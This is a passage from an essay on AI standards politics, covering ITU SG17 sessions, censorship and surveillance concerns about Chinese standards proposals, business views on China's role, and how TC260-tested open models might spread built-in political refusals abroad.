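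In June 2026, SG17 accepted 71 new work items while holding 140 sessions, down from 190, in eight rooms instead of 12. ITU counts the reduction in sessions as a gain in efficiency, but it also gives delegates fewer chances to raise doubts about a draft. South Korea submitted more papers than China that month, so any crowding in SG17 has at least two main causes, and stricter entry rules would help more than complaints about one country.

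Human rights groups worry about censorship and surveillance. The slides for StandICT.eu's European webinar *Geopolitics of ICT Standardisation* (2024) list "values enshrined in standards" among the reasons technical standards have become political. Global Partners Digital's *Advocacy Bytes* (2024) warns about some states' efforts to expand ITU's work on AI, because governments dominate ITU and its discussions are closed. The warning is about Study Group 13, which handles future networks, but SG17 works under the same rules.

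As far as the public texts show, the international standards do not include TC260's lists of forbidden political content, which is the best answer to the fear that China is exporting censorship. The fear of surveillance is harder to dismiss. The Chinese item on data interaction describes a module that checks what users type into a generative AI service. The same standard would let a bank catch attackers or a police state catch dissidents. American and European security products have the same problem. ITU could be less secretive, though, since groups that know about censorship can't warn against a clause they aren't allowed to read.

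Many companies regard Chinese participation as normal and useful. The US-China Business Council interviewed people from more than 30 member companies and other organisations for *China in International Standards Setting*. It concluded that China's growing role had brought "immense value" to standards bodies, but called for cooperation to limit possible distortions. The council's members do business in China and have reason to soften their criticism. But they also have to build products to the resulting standards, so they would suffer if Chinese experts regularly made those standards worse.

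Sheehan and Singer expect China's domestic standards to affect the rest of the world even without going through an international committee, because so much AI development happens in China. If a Chinese company trains a model to pass TC260's tests and then releases it for anyone to download, a developer in Brazil who builds on it may also get some of its refusals on Chinese politics, even if Brazil voted against China's proposals in ISO.
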